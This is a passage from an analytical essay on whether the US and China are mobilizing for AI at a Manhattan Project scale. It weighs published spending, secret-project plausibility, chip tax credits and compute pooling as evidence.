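All these comparisons depend on published figures, which could leave out a secret project, as the Manhattan Project was. A project of that size, scaled to today's GDP, would cost $131 billion a year, about 12% of the Pentagon's 2026 budget. About $100 billion of that would go on hardware, a seventh of the four big technology companies' total spending. A purchase that large would be hard to hide in the sales of Nvidia and TSMC, which publish their accounts every quarter. A secret project of $10 billion is much more plausible, since it would take only 1% of the defence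 budget. The United States could therefore have reached Carlini's threshold in secret, but probably not Berg and Ho's.

The doubt is greater for China. Matching the Manhattan Project's share would take about $86 billion a year, $26 billion more than the high estimate. That difference is about 14% of the 2025 science budget, and China publishes too little detail to rule out additional AI spending of that size.

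The tax credit for chip factories has no cap, so the American total could also be too low. If Intel and TSMC completed their announced American plans within five years and claimed 35% on everything, their credits would cost the government $18.6 billion a year. The main table also counts the immediate deduction of equipment costs only for Stargate. Extending it to all the equipment the four big companies buy would add roughly $11 billion. With both changes, the central American estimate would rise from $20 billion to $45 billion, or 0.14% of GDP. Even on these deliberately generous assumptions, that is a third of the Manhattan Project's share.

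If Congress had granted OpenAI's request for a wider 35% credit that covered AI data centres, and half of the four companies' $730 billion qualified, the credit would cost about $128 billion a year, or 0.39% of GDP. The United States would then be spending almost exactly the Manhattan Project's share of GDP on AI. Public spending would reach the scenarios' scale, but this would not be state mobilization in the sense of a government directing the effort, because the companies would still decide what to build.

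Conversely, governments can gain influence without appropriating new money, which is the best reason to distrust a comparison of budgets. Neither the Intel deal nor the ban on Anthropic needed a new appropriation, and the order that pools rivals' compute in one ending of AI 2027 wouldn't need one either. Low public spending is therefore poor evidence that mobilization isn't happening.

Pooled compute is better evidence because it would be hard to miss. The companies rent their chips to thousands of customers, and an order to hand over a large part of them would leave many customers without service. Nothing like that has happened in either country.
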